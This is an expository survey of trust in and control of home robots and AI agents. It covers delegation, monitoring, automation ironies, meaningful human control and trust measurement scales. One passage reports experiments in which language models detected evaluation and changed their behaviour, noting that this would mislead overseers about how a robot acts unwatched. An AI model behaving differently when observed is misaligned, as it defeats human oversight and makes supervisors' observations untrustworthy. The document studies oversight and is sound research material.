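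Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the beliefs are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone assume. But they also point out that trusting someone's abilities includes trusting him to deal with obstacles, so a more able robot also has more usable routes. This is a reason to doubt that the beliefs are independent. The product is therefore more useful for separating the causes of failure than for measurement.

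As in Mayer and colleagues' account, whether the woman delegates depends on the risk as well as on her trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that people differ in how much risk they accept, and that they may also have a limit on "acceptable damage" and refuse to risk any loss above that limit, however unlikely the loss is and however much they could gain. The woman might never send the robot with insulin, even if it failed only once in ten thousand trips. Castelfranchi and Falcone think that good artificial decision-makers should have such a limit too. But the limit seems to work better as a description of how people decide than as a rule, because applied strictly it would also stop her from driving over with the insulin herself, given the chance of a fatal crash.

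### Watching and stepping in

In *Trust and control* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone treat control as feedback plus intervention and distinguish five ways of intervening. The woman can stop the errand. She can take the job away from the robot and substitute someone else, such as a neighbour who carries the bag the rest of the way. She can correct the task, for instance by redirecting the robot to an aunt's house where her father is having dinner. She can specify the task more closely by telling the robot which entrance to use. Or she can repair it, still relying on the robot to do its original job but adding whatever is missing, such as a call to her father to unlock the door.

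Whether control competes with trust depends on what she is trusting. Strict trust is trust in the robot's own ability and disposition, and is close to what Mayer and colleagues defined as trust that holds irrespective of monitoring. Broad trust is confidence that her father will get his medicine, taking into account the robot, the stairwell, the neighbour and anything she does herself. If she watches the camera because she thinks the robot may drop the pills, she lacks strict trust in it to that extent. But the camera and the neighbour's key may raise her broad trust enough for her to send a robot she would otherwise leave at home. *Trust and control* therefore describes control both as opposed to strict trust and as completing it.

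Conversely, someone who trusts a courier's abilities and loyalty can accept a riskier neighbourhood and less supervision. Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that surveillance and contracts are aspects of trust rather than replacements for it. This makes the term very broad, since a jailer would then trust a chained prisoner not to leave. A follower of Annette Baier would say that the jailer only relies on the chain, which seems right in his case. The distinction still matters whichever word is used, because the woman needs to know how much of her confidence rests on the robot and how much on the neighbour.

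Control also depends on trust. She has to trust the camera, the network, the alert on her phone, the neighbour, and the robot to stop when she tells it to. The difficulty grows when one machine supervises another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind for handing tasks to AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider a chain in which A delegates to B and B passes part of the work to C. A often cannot watch C, so A has to monitor how well B monitors C. They suggest that an outside body could certify B's monitoring, but A would then have to trust that body, and every such chain includes someone relying on something that nobody checks.

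Control has two functions in the theory. "Influencing" control prevents mistakes and violations because the trusted party knows that someone is watching. A courier may hurry because the customer can follow him on a map. "Safety" control limits the damage once something has gone wrong, and it works even if the courier doesn't know anyone is watching. Influencing control can raise strict trust because it makes the courier more punctual. But it can also make people less reliable. A carer who feels spied on may stop using her judgement and do only what the camera can see.

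Castelfranchi and Falcone doubted that influencing control would matter much for the artificial agents of their day. This kind of control works only on an agent that knows it is being watched and cares about the consequences, and a delivery robot in 2000 would have run the same program whether or not anyone was watching. It could still influence the company responsible for the robot, which has a reason to fix faults if its customers keep records.

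The doubt looks weaker now. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Those were controlled tests of software, but engineers have begun to use such models in robots. If a robot handled pills more carefully whenever it detected an observer, it would do better on the evenings when the woman watched, but her observations would mislead her about how it behaves alone.

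### An illustration with numbers

The figures here are invented. Let p be the chance that the robot does the errand properly by itself. If it makes a fault, let d be the chance that the woman notices in time, and if she notices, let r be the chance that her intervention works. The chance that her father gets his medicine is then

p + (1 − p)dr.

If the environment causes no problems of its own, her strict trust should match p and her broad trust should match the whole expression. Influencing control would raise p, and safety control consists of d and r.

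With p = 0.90, d = 0.80 and r = 0.75, the result is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.96. The robot fails on ten evenings in a hundred, and she rescues six of them. Suppose she then buys a better robot, with p = 0.95. Because it rarely fails, she pays less attention, and d falls to 0.30. The result is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.75, or about 0.961. The new robot fails half as often, but her father is hardly any safer. If she had stayed as attentive as before, the result would have been 0.98. If d fell below about 0.27, he would be worse off than with the old robot.

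She benefits by spending far less of her evening watching. That may be a sensible exchange if she knows she is making it. If she believes it has also made her safer, her broad trust is too high, even if she is right about the robot.

The formula assumes that an errand either succeeds or fails, that a rescued errand is as good as a smooth one, and that watching the robot does not change how it performs. It also assumes that the supervisor never spoils an errand that was going well. Suppose she spoils 2 per cent of such errands, perhaps by calling the robot back when it has only paused for a lift. With the first robot, the chance of success falls from 0.96 to 0.942. With a robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 by itself, and a supervisor as alert as she was at first, the chance is about 0.976, which is lower than the robot's 0.99 without her. Her mistakes do more harm with a better robot because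 more of its errands would have succeeded without her.

Using a single value of d also assumes that all faults are equally noticeable. But if the network fails, the robot may lose its way and the supervisor's phone may miss the alert at the same time, so she may catch none of these faults even if she catches 80 per cent of faults overall.

### Better machines and worse supervisors

The fall in her attention was an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect one. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) studied industrial plants and flight decks where a machine runs the process and a person takes over when it goes wrong. She cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people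 can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge accepted the use of "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people.

Bainbridge also gave reasons why r should fall. Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while one out of practice makes it swing above and below the target. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. Something has probably gone wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators,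 which later generations could not be expected to have. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Some faults are hard for even an alert supervisor to see, because automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is too late to correct. For example, a robot with a weakening motor could set off a little earlier each week and still arrive on time until the motor failed. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", although gradual decline under strain is often considered a virtue in people.

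She found a deeper problem where a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. He cannot follow them as fast as the computer makes them, and if he disagrees, it is unclear why anyone should prefer his judgement. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This limits the woman less in the prescription case, because she cannot check how the robot plans its route but can easily check whether her father has his pills. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring a task's outcome from monitoring its process. Monitoring the process takes more resources, but they consider it essential for long or critical tasks. Checking the outcome at five past eight is enough if a late dose does no harm, but checking only the outcome would not be enough for a robot frying something on the stove.

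Bainbridge's paper is a short review, and its argument fits some people who oversee robots better than others. It fits a support desk employee who watches forty robots at once, and drivers of partly automated cars, much better than a woman who waits for an alert from the robot that gives her father his pills. She does not have to watch a display, and she will not forget how to hand him a pill, though she may well forget which pills he now takes if the robot has handled them for a year.

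For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower failures, people could practise on simulators or run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose giving people some tasks that an AI could have done, purely to keep them in practice. Bainbridge advised against staging faults to keep operators awake, because the operators would then stop trusting the system. She also reported a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

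Writers on software agents have taken up her argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts it this way: "Oversight degrades the overseer". This is true of overseers who only watch, but it need not be true of those who keep doing some of the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. Counting approvals therefore does not measure d. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) suggests that someone who delegates a lot but recovers quickly from trouble may supervise better than someone who delegates little and inspects none of it.

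Tomašev and colleagues warn against countering inattention with frequent requests to confirm the machine's decisions, because these produce alarm fatigue and approval by habit. They would ask for a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's complaint to the standard remedies of her own discipline, such as training, procedures and design, each of which can add to the problem it is meant to solve.

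### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The discussion so far concerns whether the medicine arrives. A different theory of control starts with who is responsible when it doesn't, which at a success rate of 96 per cent is four evenings in every hundred. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted to preserve such control but did not say exactly what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to define it. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process and affects the result, but may know too little to control it in any meaningful sense.

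They propose two necessary conditions, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Likewise, a robot that gave the pills to whoever sat in the green armchair would give them to the wrong person if a guest sat there.

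The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Home robots could easily produce the same gap. The engineers may know that a robot confuses similar packets but assume that customers check them, while the daughter knows that her family will blame her but assumes that the robot reads labels perfectly.

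Meaningful control does not require anyone to watch or intervene during the errand, unlike the control that Castelfranchi and Falcone describe. A robot could meet the tracking condition with d and r at zero if it responded properly to the right reasons by itself. Tracking is then a quality of the robot, and much the same quality that makes strict trust in it reasonable, so this control does not compete with trust. A woman who watches every step and can stop the robot at once may still lack meaningful control if neither she nor anyone else understands what the robot can do.

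People can also help a system meet the tracking condition by changing its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control in a lane without cyclists. Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that the separate lane raises external trust, and in both theories the car itself is no better than before.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, and is plainly to blame. The tracking condition also requires a system to respond to human reasons without specifying whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this depends on the setting: a driverless car should follow the traffic rules rather than its owner's interpretation of them, and a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than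 a robot in a shop. But if a father wants to sleep and his daughter wants him woken for his pills, the condition does not determine which of them the robot should obey.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in the tracking account. As Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) present his argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the system has to track the reasons that count in favour of an action, not just those that motivate its user. Some of those reasons may apply to everybody. If a man will fall ill without his medicine, anyone has a reason to bring it. A robot that responds to this reason is not responding to his daughter in particular, so tracking cannot show that she is the responsible one. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons reach the system through somebody's role, as a supervisor's duty to her students does. They accept that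 this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. A pharmacist clearly has one, but it is less clear whether a daughter does when the robot belongs to her father.

Another difficulty is that a system can respond well to each situation but still fail over the whole series. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, develop the tracking condition for cars that switch between human and automatic driving. A car might brake, merge and give way correctly but still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues apply the point to a software secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason each time, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. Similarly, a robot might have good reason on any one evening to let a tired father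 sleep through his dose, but after a month he might have missed half his pills.

Watching single actions would not reveal such a pattern, and Baum and colleagues argue that stopping to approve each one would defeat the purpose of delegating. They want the user to do more beforehand by setting out the purposes of the task, the limits of the system's authority, what it should weigh and when it must hand control back, and then to review what happened and revise the instructions. The daughter might tell the robot that it may let her father sleep through a dose once, but must call her if he misses two in a week.

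Others are trying to measure the two conditions and to apply them to groups of robots. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with robot swarms in emergencies, treats meaningful control as a property of the whole arrangement, including training and later review. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies partly automated driving, combining drivers' behaviour with their own reports. These reports can show whether drivers feel in control, but a driver may feel fully in control of a car whose limits she has misunderstood. The tracing condition is meant to rule out that misunderstanding.

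Instructions given in advance reduce the need to watch the robot but do not remove the need for strict trust. The rule about two missed doses works only if the robot can distinguish a swallowed pill from one left under a napkin. Baum and colleagues allow for a separate monitor that raises the alarm when the system does not, but somebody then has to notice if the monitor stops working.

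## Questionnaires: what trust scales ask and what their scores mean

Strict trust and broad trust both rest on beliefs, so researchers usually learn about them by asking people. Heron and Lau observe in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) that in most studies of trust in robots, people fill in a questionnaire after a short session with the machine. A trust scale is a set of questionnaire items whose ratings a researcher combines into a score. Scores are easy to compare, but two people with opposite opinions of the robot can get the same score.

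### Twelve statements and one score

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built the best-known trust scale from people's judgments about words rather than from a theory. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics first judged which words related to trust, and the researchers kept 96. Then 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, some thinking of trust in general, others of trust between people or trust in automated systems. Another 30 people compared the 30 words with the strongest ratings, judging how similar the words in each of the 435 pairs were. The researchers sorted the words into 12 groups by meaning and wrote a statement for each group.

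"Obligation" was on the list of 96 words but not among the final 30. "Promise" was among them, grouped with honesty, reliability, friendship and love, and the researchers wrote "The system is reliable" for that group. They wrote "The system is deceptive" for the group that included "betray". Philosophers use promises and betrayal to distinguish trust from mere reliance, but neither word appears on the scale.

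Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue, check published scales against 13 guidelines. They say the 12 groups used for Jian and colleagues' scale seem to come from ratings of trust between people, not trust in machines. The groups match the diagram labelled as human-human trust, but the paper's text describes similar groups as the ones for machines, so Jian and colleagues may have swapped two captions. The reviewers also found it unclear whether anyone had tested the finished statements before publication. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and asked for experiments to validate it.

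People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements express distrust, so the researcher subtracts those ratings from 8 and then averages all 12. Suppose the woman thinks her home robot is excellent at carrying medicine but secretly records her father's kitchen for advertisers. Her brother thinks the robot is honest but clumsy. Their invented ratings might look like this:

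| Statement about the robot | Woman's rating | Points | Brother's rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (reversed) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Underhanded (reversed) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of it (reversed) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| I am wary of it (reversed) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Will cause harm (reversed) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| I am confident in it | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Provides security | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
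| Has integrity | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Dependable | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Reliable | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| I can trust it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I am familiar with it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **49** | | **49** |

The woman and the brother both average 4.08, but a more dexterous robot would increase only his trust. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that they trust the robot equally. If the researcher forgot to reverse the five distrust statements, the woman would score 4.9 and the brother 3.1, a difference caused entirely by the scoring mistake.

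Jian and colleagues used a single score because they concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. The more closely participants linked a word to trust, the less closely they linked it to distrust, with correlations of about −0.95. But the participants were judging words, not a machine. A person can apply both "reliable" and "deceptive" to the same robot, even if the words may have opposing associations.

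### A score that looks like a success rate

Schaefer wrote her scale specifically for robots. The HRI (human-robot interaction) Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists its 40 items. Respondents estimate, in steps of ten, what percentage of the time a robot will, for instance, be dependable, friendly or unresponsive, or will malfunction, tell the truth or protect people. The researcher reverses the scores for faults, so that malfunctioning 20 per cent of the time counts as 80, and averages the answers. Schaefer also recommended a 14-item short form, though the database's reviewers could find only 11 of those items in her paper.

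*Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) describes a typical use, in which participants answered the 14 items before and after meeting a robot. The experimenters interpreted a score of 0 as no trust and 100 as complete trust.

The difference between such a score and the robot's success rate is not a reliable measure of overtrust or undertrust, because the score includes answers about more than performance. Suppose the woman answers 90 for "reliable", 90 for "function successfully", 30 for "friendly" and 0 for "conscious", all of which are among the 40 items. These four answers average 52.5. If the robot succeeds on 90 evenings out of 100, she has judged its performance correctly, and her average is lower only because she doesn't find the robot very friendly or think it is conscious.

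Single items are more useful for calibration. If a user answers 100 to "function successfully" and the robot succeeds on 90 of 100 evenings, she overestimates it by ten points, as long as she and the researcher count the same things as success.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) criticises the percentage format, because it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the time a machine acts consistently. It also objects to items that treat the machine as a person, such as the one about being conscious. The short form poses another difficulty for autonomous robots, because two of its items are about how often the robot will follow directions and perform exactly as instructed. A robot that gave the father tomorrow's dose because he asked for it would score high on both, but the woman would be right to trust it less.

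### Separate scores for performance and morality

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman wanted a scale that would distinguish the woman from her brother. Their Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), has 16 words or short phrases that a person rates from 0 to 7. Eight concern capacity, called performance in the later version. Four of these describe reliability, such as "predictable" and "consistent", and four describe ability, such as "skilled" and "meticulous". The other eight concern morality, with four for ethics ("principled", "has integrity") and four for sincerity ("candid", "genuine").

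The researcher averages each group of eight. The woman might score 6 for capacity and 1 for moral trust, while her brother might score 1 for capacity and 6 for moral trust. Averaging the two scores would give both people 3.5, so the scale is useful only if researchers report the scores separately.

People can also answer "Does Not Fit", and the researcher then leaves that item out of the average. This lets them skip qualities that don't seem to apply to a robot, such as sincerity in a vacuum cleaner, but it also means a score can be based on very few ratings. For example, someone who rates "ethical" at 2 and marks the other seven moral words as not fitting gets a moral trust score of 2.

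Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, explain how they formed these groups and later revised them. For the revision, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into two to six bins and could then name the bins. Their names fell into five families: competent, reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. The current version has 20 items, four for each family. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists them, and the benevolent ones include "kind" and "has goodwill". People can therefore rate goodwill, Annette Baier's condition for trust, from 0 to 7.

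People distinguish the five families less sharply when they rate an actual robot or person than when they sort words. Malle and Ullman report that the five scores often correlate above 0.5 and usually form only two groups in statistical analysis, performance and morality. They argue that correlated scores can still change separately. In Ullman's dissertation, for example, news of an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores.

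*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports similar evidence from a small experiment with a physical robot. A hidden operator controlled a humanoid about 32 centimetres tall, which first violated participants' trust and later tried to repair it. After the violation, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). Technical faults had reduced the sample from 24 people to 14, so the second result is weak evidence that performance trust held steady. The fall in moral trust is better supported, and it suggests that people will give a small robot lower moral ratings because of what it does, even when they might hesitate to call it a moral agent.

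### Trying the twelve statements on written stories

Jian and colleagues asked for their scale to be validated. Twenty-five years later, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) published the most thorough test of it so far, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They recruited 270 people in the United States through an online panel in January 2023. Each read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans or an app that diagnoses illness. In one version of the phone story, the assistant had recommended a good plan the last time. In the other, its top recommendation had been a plan with poor reception and too little data, which the customer had to keep for six months.

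People who read about good performance gave higher scores for all three systems. The car, for example, averaged 4.55 when it performed well and 2.95 when it performed badly. The differences ranged from 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological study.

A second group of 270 read stories about integrity, with a flight-booking app in place of the medical one. In the low-integrity phone story, the assistant put companies that had paid for placement at the top of its list without telling the customer. Scores again fell, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the scale responds to both performance and integrity. The integrity result is harder to interpret, because this customer also ended up with an unnecessarily expensive plan, so the assistant had performed badly too. Both kinds of failure lower the same total, so researchers cannot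 tell from a low score alone which one occurred.

The scores predicted whether people said they would use the system. Together with age, education, general attitudes and the version of the story, they accounted for at least 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions. But participants rated their trust in an imaginary system and then immediately said whether they would use it, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. McGrath and colleagues recommend testing the scale against behaviour. They also found that higher scores were more consistently associated with a general readiness to trust machines than with a readiness to trust other people.

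The results cast doubt on the single dimension. In the first study, the answers split into two groups, with the statements of confidence in one and most of the statements of distrust in the other. Wariness belonged partly to both, but in the second study it grouped with distrust. Two earlier studies by other researchers had found a similar split. In the invented example, separate averages would distinguish the woman from her brother. She would get 3.0 on the distrust statements after reversal and 4.9 on the rest, and he would get 5.2 and 3.3. But the split does not match the one between morality and performance, because "has integrity" is in the same group as "reliable". McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the split may be a by-product of the wording, since the distrust statements are the reversed ones.

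They keep the single score partly because the answers to the 12 items agree so closely. Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people answer the items more alike, was 0.94. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a comparison of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) warn against this use of alpha. It assumes that the items measure one thing, so it cannot prove that they do, and simply adding items raises it. Razin and Feigh recommend a value below 0.95, or even below 0.9, because a higher one suggests that some items are redundant.

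Twelve items take too long to answer repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short form. It keeps the three statements that performed best: "I am confident in [the system]", "I can trust [the system]" and "[The system] is reliable". Its alpha is 0.97 with only three items, so people treat them as nearly the same question.

Two further tests of the short form used descriptions of the phone assistant. In one, 182 people read about its performance, and in the other, 180 read about its integrity. Half of each group used the full scale and half the short one. The difference in performance changed scores somewhat more on the short form than on the full scale (2.1 standard deviations against 1.6), and the difference in integrity changed them about equally (1.9 against 1.8). Integrity affected short-form scores even though none of the form's statements mentions it, presumably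 because people who learn that an assistant takes money for recommendations lose confidence in it generally. In the invented example, however, the woman would score 5.7 on the short form and her brother 2.7. Her belief that the robot spies on her father would affect her score only through her rating of "I can trust it".

All four studies used written stories, and only the car comes close to being an autonomous robot. Readers face no risk, cannot watch the machine recover from a mistake and learn only what the writer includes. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) criticizes the validation of Schaefer's scale and the MDMT on similar grounds, because people responded to descriptions of robots. A scale that works on descriptions may be less reliable for people who have a robot at home.

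### Words that people will not apply to a robot

Researchers can still use a story to check whether the questions make sense to people. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues let participants mark any item as not applying to this robot or as not applying to robots in general. They analysed answers from 78 people, who watched a text video about a robot guiding them through an office building. The robot first led them into the wrong room and spun round in circles. Later, a fire alarm went off, and the robot beckoned them away from a lit exit sign. Each participant then filled in one of four sets of items: a scale of willingness to rely on the robot, Schaefer's 14 items, the capacity half of the MDMT or its moral half.

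Participants given the moral half marked, on average, 34 per cent of its items as not applying to robots in general. Almost half of them rejected "principled", and about 43 per cent rejected "truthful" and "benevolent". The average was 7 per cent for the capacity half and zero for the other two scales. Participants marked about 15 per cent of Schaefer's items as not applying to the particular robot in the study, including "communicate with people", which was a poor fit for a robot that could not talk.

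Participants' explanations help to interpret these scores. Some rated the robot high on honesty because it was unable to lie, while others gave low ratings on moral words because it had no feelings. Both groups may have seen the robot as a machine without a mind, a view that raised one group's scores and lowered the other's. Some participants rated the programmer instead. One wrote that "Robots are only as good as their creator", so a high moral score from that person would reflect trust in an engineer.

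In a second study, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues had 126 people fill in all four sets of items. Half could mark items as not applicable, and the rest had to rate every item. Some read the evacuation story, and others read about a humanoid robot that promised not to immobilise them in a computer game, did it anyway and apologised. Among those who could mark items as not applicable, readers of the evacuation story marked 19 per cent of the moral items as not applying to robots in general, compared with only 4 per cent for readers of the game story, even though both groups were asked about all robots.

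Forcing people to answer did not significantly change any of the totals. For the evacuation robot, the moral items averaged 4.03 out of 7 in both groups. This is reassuring for researchers who have used the scales without the extra answers. However, each group had only 30 to 35 people, so a difference of almost half a point could have gone undetected.

The total score can stay the same even when the meaning of the ratings changes. Participants were more likely to choose "neither agree nor disagree", or 0 per cent on Schaefer's items, when many people considered an item inapplicable. So someone who rates a robot 4 for "principled" may think it is moderately principled or may find the question absurd. A 0 for "communicate with people" looks like a serious failing, but the person may mean only that the robot has no voice. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend keeping the moral items, offering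 the extra answers and reporting how often people choose them.

*Mortal vs. Machine* goes further and leaves benevolence out of a new scale for comparing robots with human colleagues, because existing items make many people drop out and because current robots cannot have genuine goodwill. The first reason is practical and sound, but the second is mistaken because a trust scale measures what people believe about a robot, whether or not they are right. A researcher studying overtrust needs to know if an elderly man believes that his robot wishes him well, especially if that belief is false.

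### How researchers use and alter the scales

Many researchers use no established scale. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, found that 26.5 per cent of articles used questions written for the particular study, such as how trustworthy the robot seemed. Another 20.6 per cent used a validated instrument, and 8.8 per cent relied mainly on interviews or similar reports. McGrath and colleagues cite an earlier review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology, as well as many single questions.

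Razin and Feigh blame the variety of trust questionnaires on divisions between research groups, which keep to the measures they know, and on newcomers, who write their own when they can't choose between the existing ones. They still think the better questionnaires are converging on one underlying structure of trust. Some of that agreement may come from borrowing. Schaefer's scale and the MDMT both include items taken from earlier scales and literature, so they would resemble the older scales even if those had left something out.

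The scales also measure trust in different things. HRI Scale Database's *HRI trust scale* lists 36 items by Yagoda and Gillan, many of which concern the operator, the supervisor, the team or the surroundings. One item is that the physical environment is reliable. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, this is closer to broad trust, while "The system is reliable" is closer to strict trust. A woman could give her robot a low score on the scale by Jian and colleagues and a high one on Yagoda and Gillan's without contradicting herself, if she had little trust in the robot but a lot in the neighbour with the key.

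The HRI Scale Database scores each scale on a checklist of how much its paper reports, which is not quite the same as how good the scale is. Yagoda and Gillan's scale gets 77 per cent, the original MDMT 62, the scale by Jian and colleagues 46, Schaefer's 31 and the revised MDMT 23. Much of the information missing for the revised MDMT is in Ullman's dissertation, according to the database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024).

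Researchers who choose the same scale often change it. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues note that studies of robots replace "the system" with "the robot" in the statements of Jian and colleagues' scale, and that some use five points instead of the original seven. A 4 is the midpoint of the seven-point version but near the top of the five-point one, so readers cannot compare the averages directly.

In a recent study, Heron and Lau used 12 reworded items from Schaefer's scale to compare two versions of a talking robot that worked without a hidden operator. The version that offered help unprompted scored higher on trust than the one that waited for questions, at least when it could understand what people said. Because the items differ from Schaefer's, the scores are more useful for comparing these two versions than for comparing either with a robot in another study.

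Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, made a more drastic change by reducing the scale by Jian and colleagues to four items, whose scores they averaged. One of the four was a new item about whether robots follow appropriate norms. They wanted to predict which of several acceptable actions a particular person would prefer a robot to take, and they included trust in a 78-item profile of each participant. Of the 20 people who completed the profile, they kept the 10 whose answers differed most. This is a reasonable way to get variety, but the group's trust scores cannot represent anyone else's.

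### Asking about obligation

The item about norms comes closer to obligation than any of the original 12, but averaging hides how people answered it. On a seven-point scale, someone who rates the norms item 2 and the other three items 6 gets an average of 5, and so does someone who rates all four items 5. Agreeing that robots follow norms is also still a prediction about how they will behave, although a person who agrees presumably accepts that there are norms for robots to follow.

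Moral trust in the MDMT has the same limitation. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* quotes a definition in which people who trust accept vulnerability because they expect the other's future actions to have certain characteristics, which may include honesty and benevolence. These are predictive expectations about moral matters. The woman may be sure that her robot will record her father's kitchen and equally sure that it ought not to. She would then give it a low moral score despite her strong normative expectation. A participant who thinks robots cannot lie may give one a high score for sincerity without believing that it owes anybody the truth.

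A researcher who wanted to measure trust that rests on obligation would therefore have to ask about it separately. The researcher could ask people how likely the robot is to bring the medicine by eight, and then who will have failed to do what they ought to have done if it does not: the robot, its maker, the pharmacist, the owner or nobody. The woman and her brother might both put the chance at 90 per cent, but if the medicine did not come, she might blame the maker and he might blame nobody. If many people chose the robot, Nickel would have some of the evidence about attitudes to machines that he called for, though Ryan could still say those people were mistaken.

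The game story suggests that people's answers would depend on what the robot had said. Readers were far more willing to apply moral words to robots after one had broken a promise. But the promise may not have caused the difference, because that robot also looked human, spoke and apologised, and the evacuation robot did none of these. To test this, an experimenter could have the same talking robot make the promise to half the participants, say nothing about its intentions to the others, and then immobilise them all.

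## Estimating trust from behaviour, bodily signals and mathematical models

A woman at work will not stop every five minutes to rate her trust in the robot that is taking her father his medicine. Researchers who want to follow her trust as it changes can record what she does, measure how her body reacts, or calculate what her trust should be from how the robot has performed. All three methods are indirect, so researchers can mistake something else for trust.

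### What people do and how their bodies react

Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sorted methods of measuring trust into self-reports, behavioural measures and physiological measures. Like Mayer and colleagues, they treat behaviour as a product of trust, not as trust itself. The table lists the main behavioural and bodily measures and other possible causes of each reading, some of which come from Kohn and colleagues. They do not list keeping one's distance as a measure, but studies of robots use it.

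| What the researcher records | Usual interpretation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Following the robot's advice | Trust | A heavy workload, or having already reached the same decision |
| Leaving the robot to work alone | Trust | A heavy workload, poor training, or no way to step in |
| Handing it a task | Trust | Tiredness, or nobody else to do the job |
| Staking money on it in a game | Trust | Generosity, or a taste for gambling |
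| Taking over | Distrust | Confidence in one's own skill, or a change of plan |
| Checking its work | Distrust | Boredom, high stakes, or a rule that requires checks |
| Keeping one's distance | Distrust | Needing room to work |
| Looking at it often | Distrust | Curiosity, or a need to coordinate movements |
| Higher skin conductance or heart rate | Distrust | Mental effort, excitement, or stress about something else |
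| Brain activity | Depends on the signal | Surprise, or concentration |

Researchers can design studies to rule out some other causes of a person's behaviour. If the robot suggests the side entrance and the woman had already chosen it, her agreement is not evidence that she trusts the robot. Some studies therefore record people's own choices first and count only the cases where the robot's advice differed from them.

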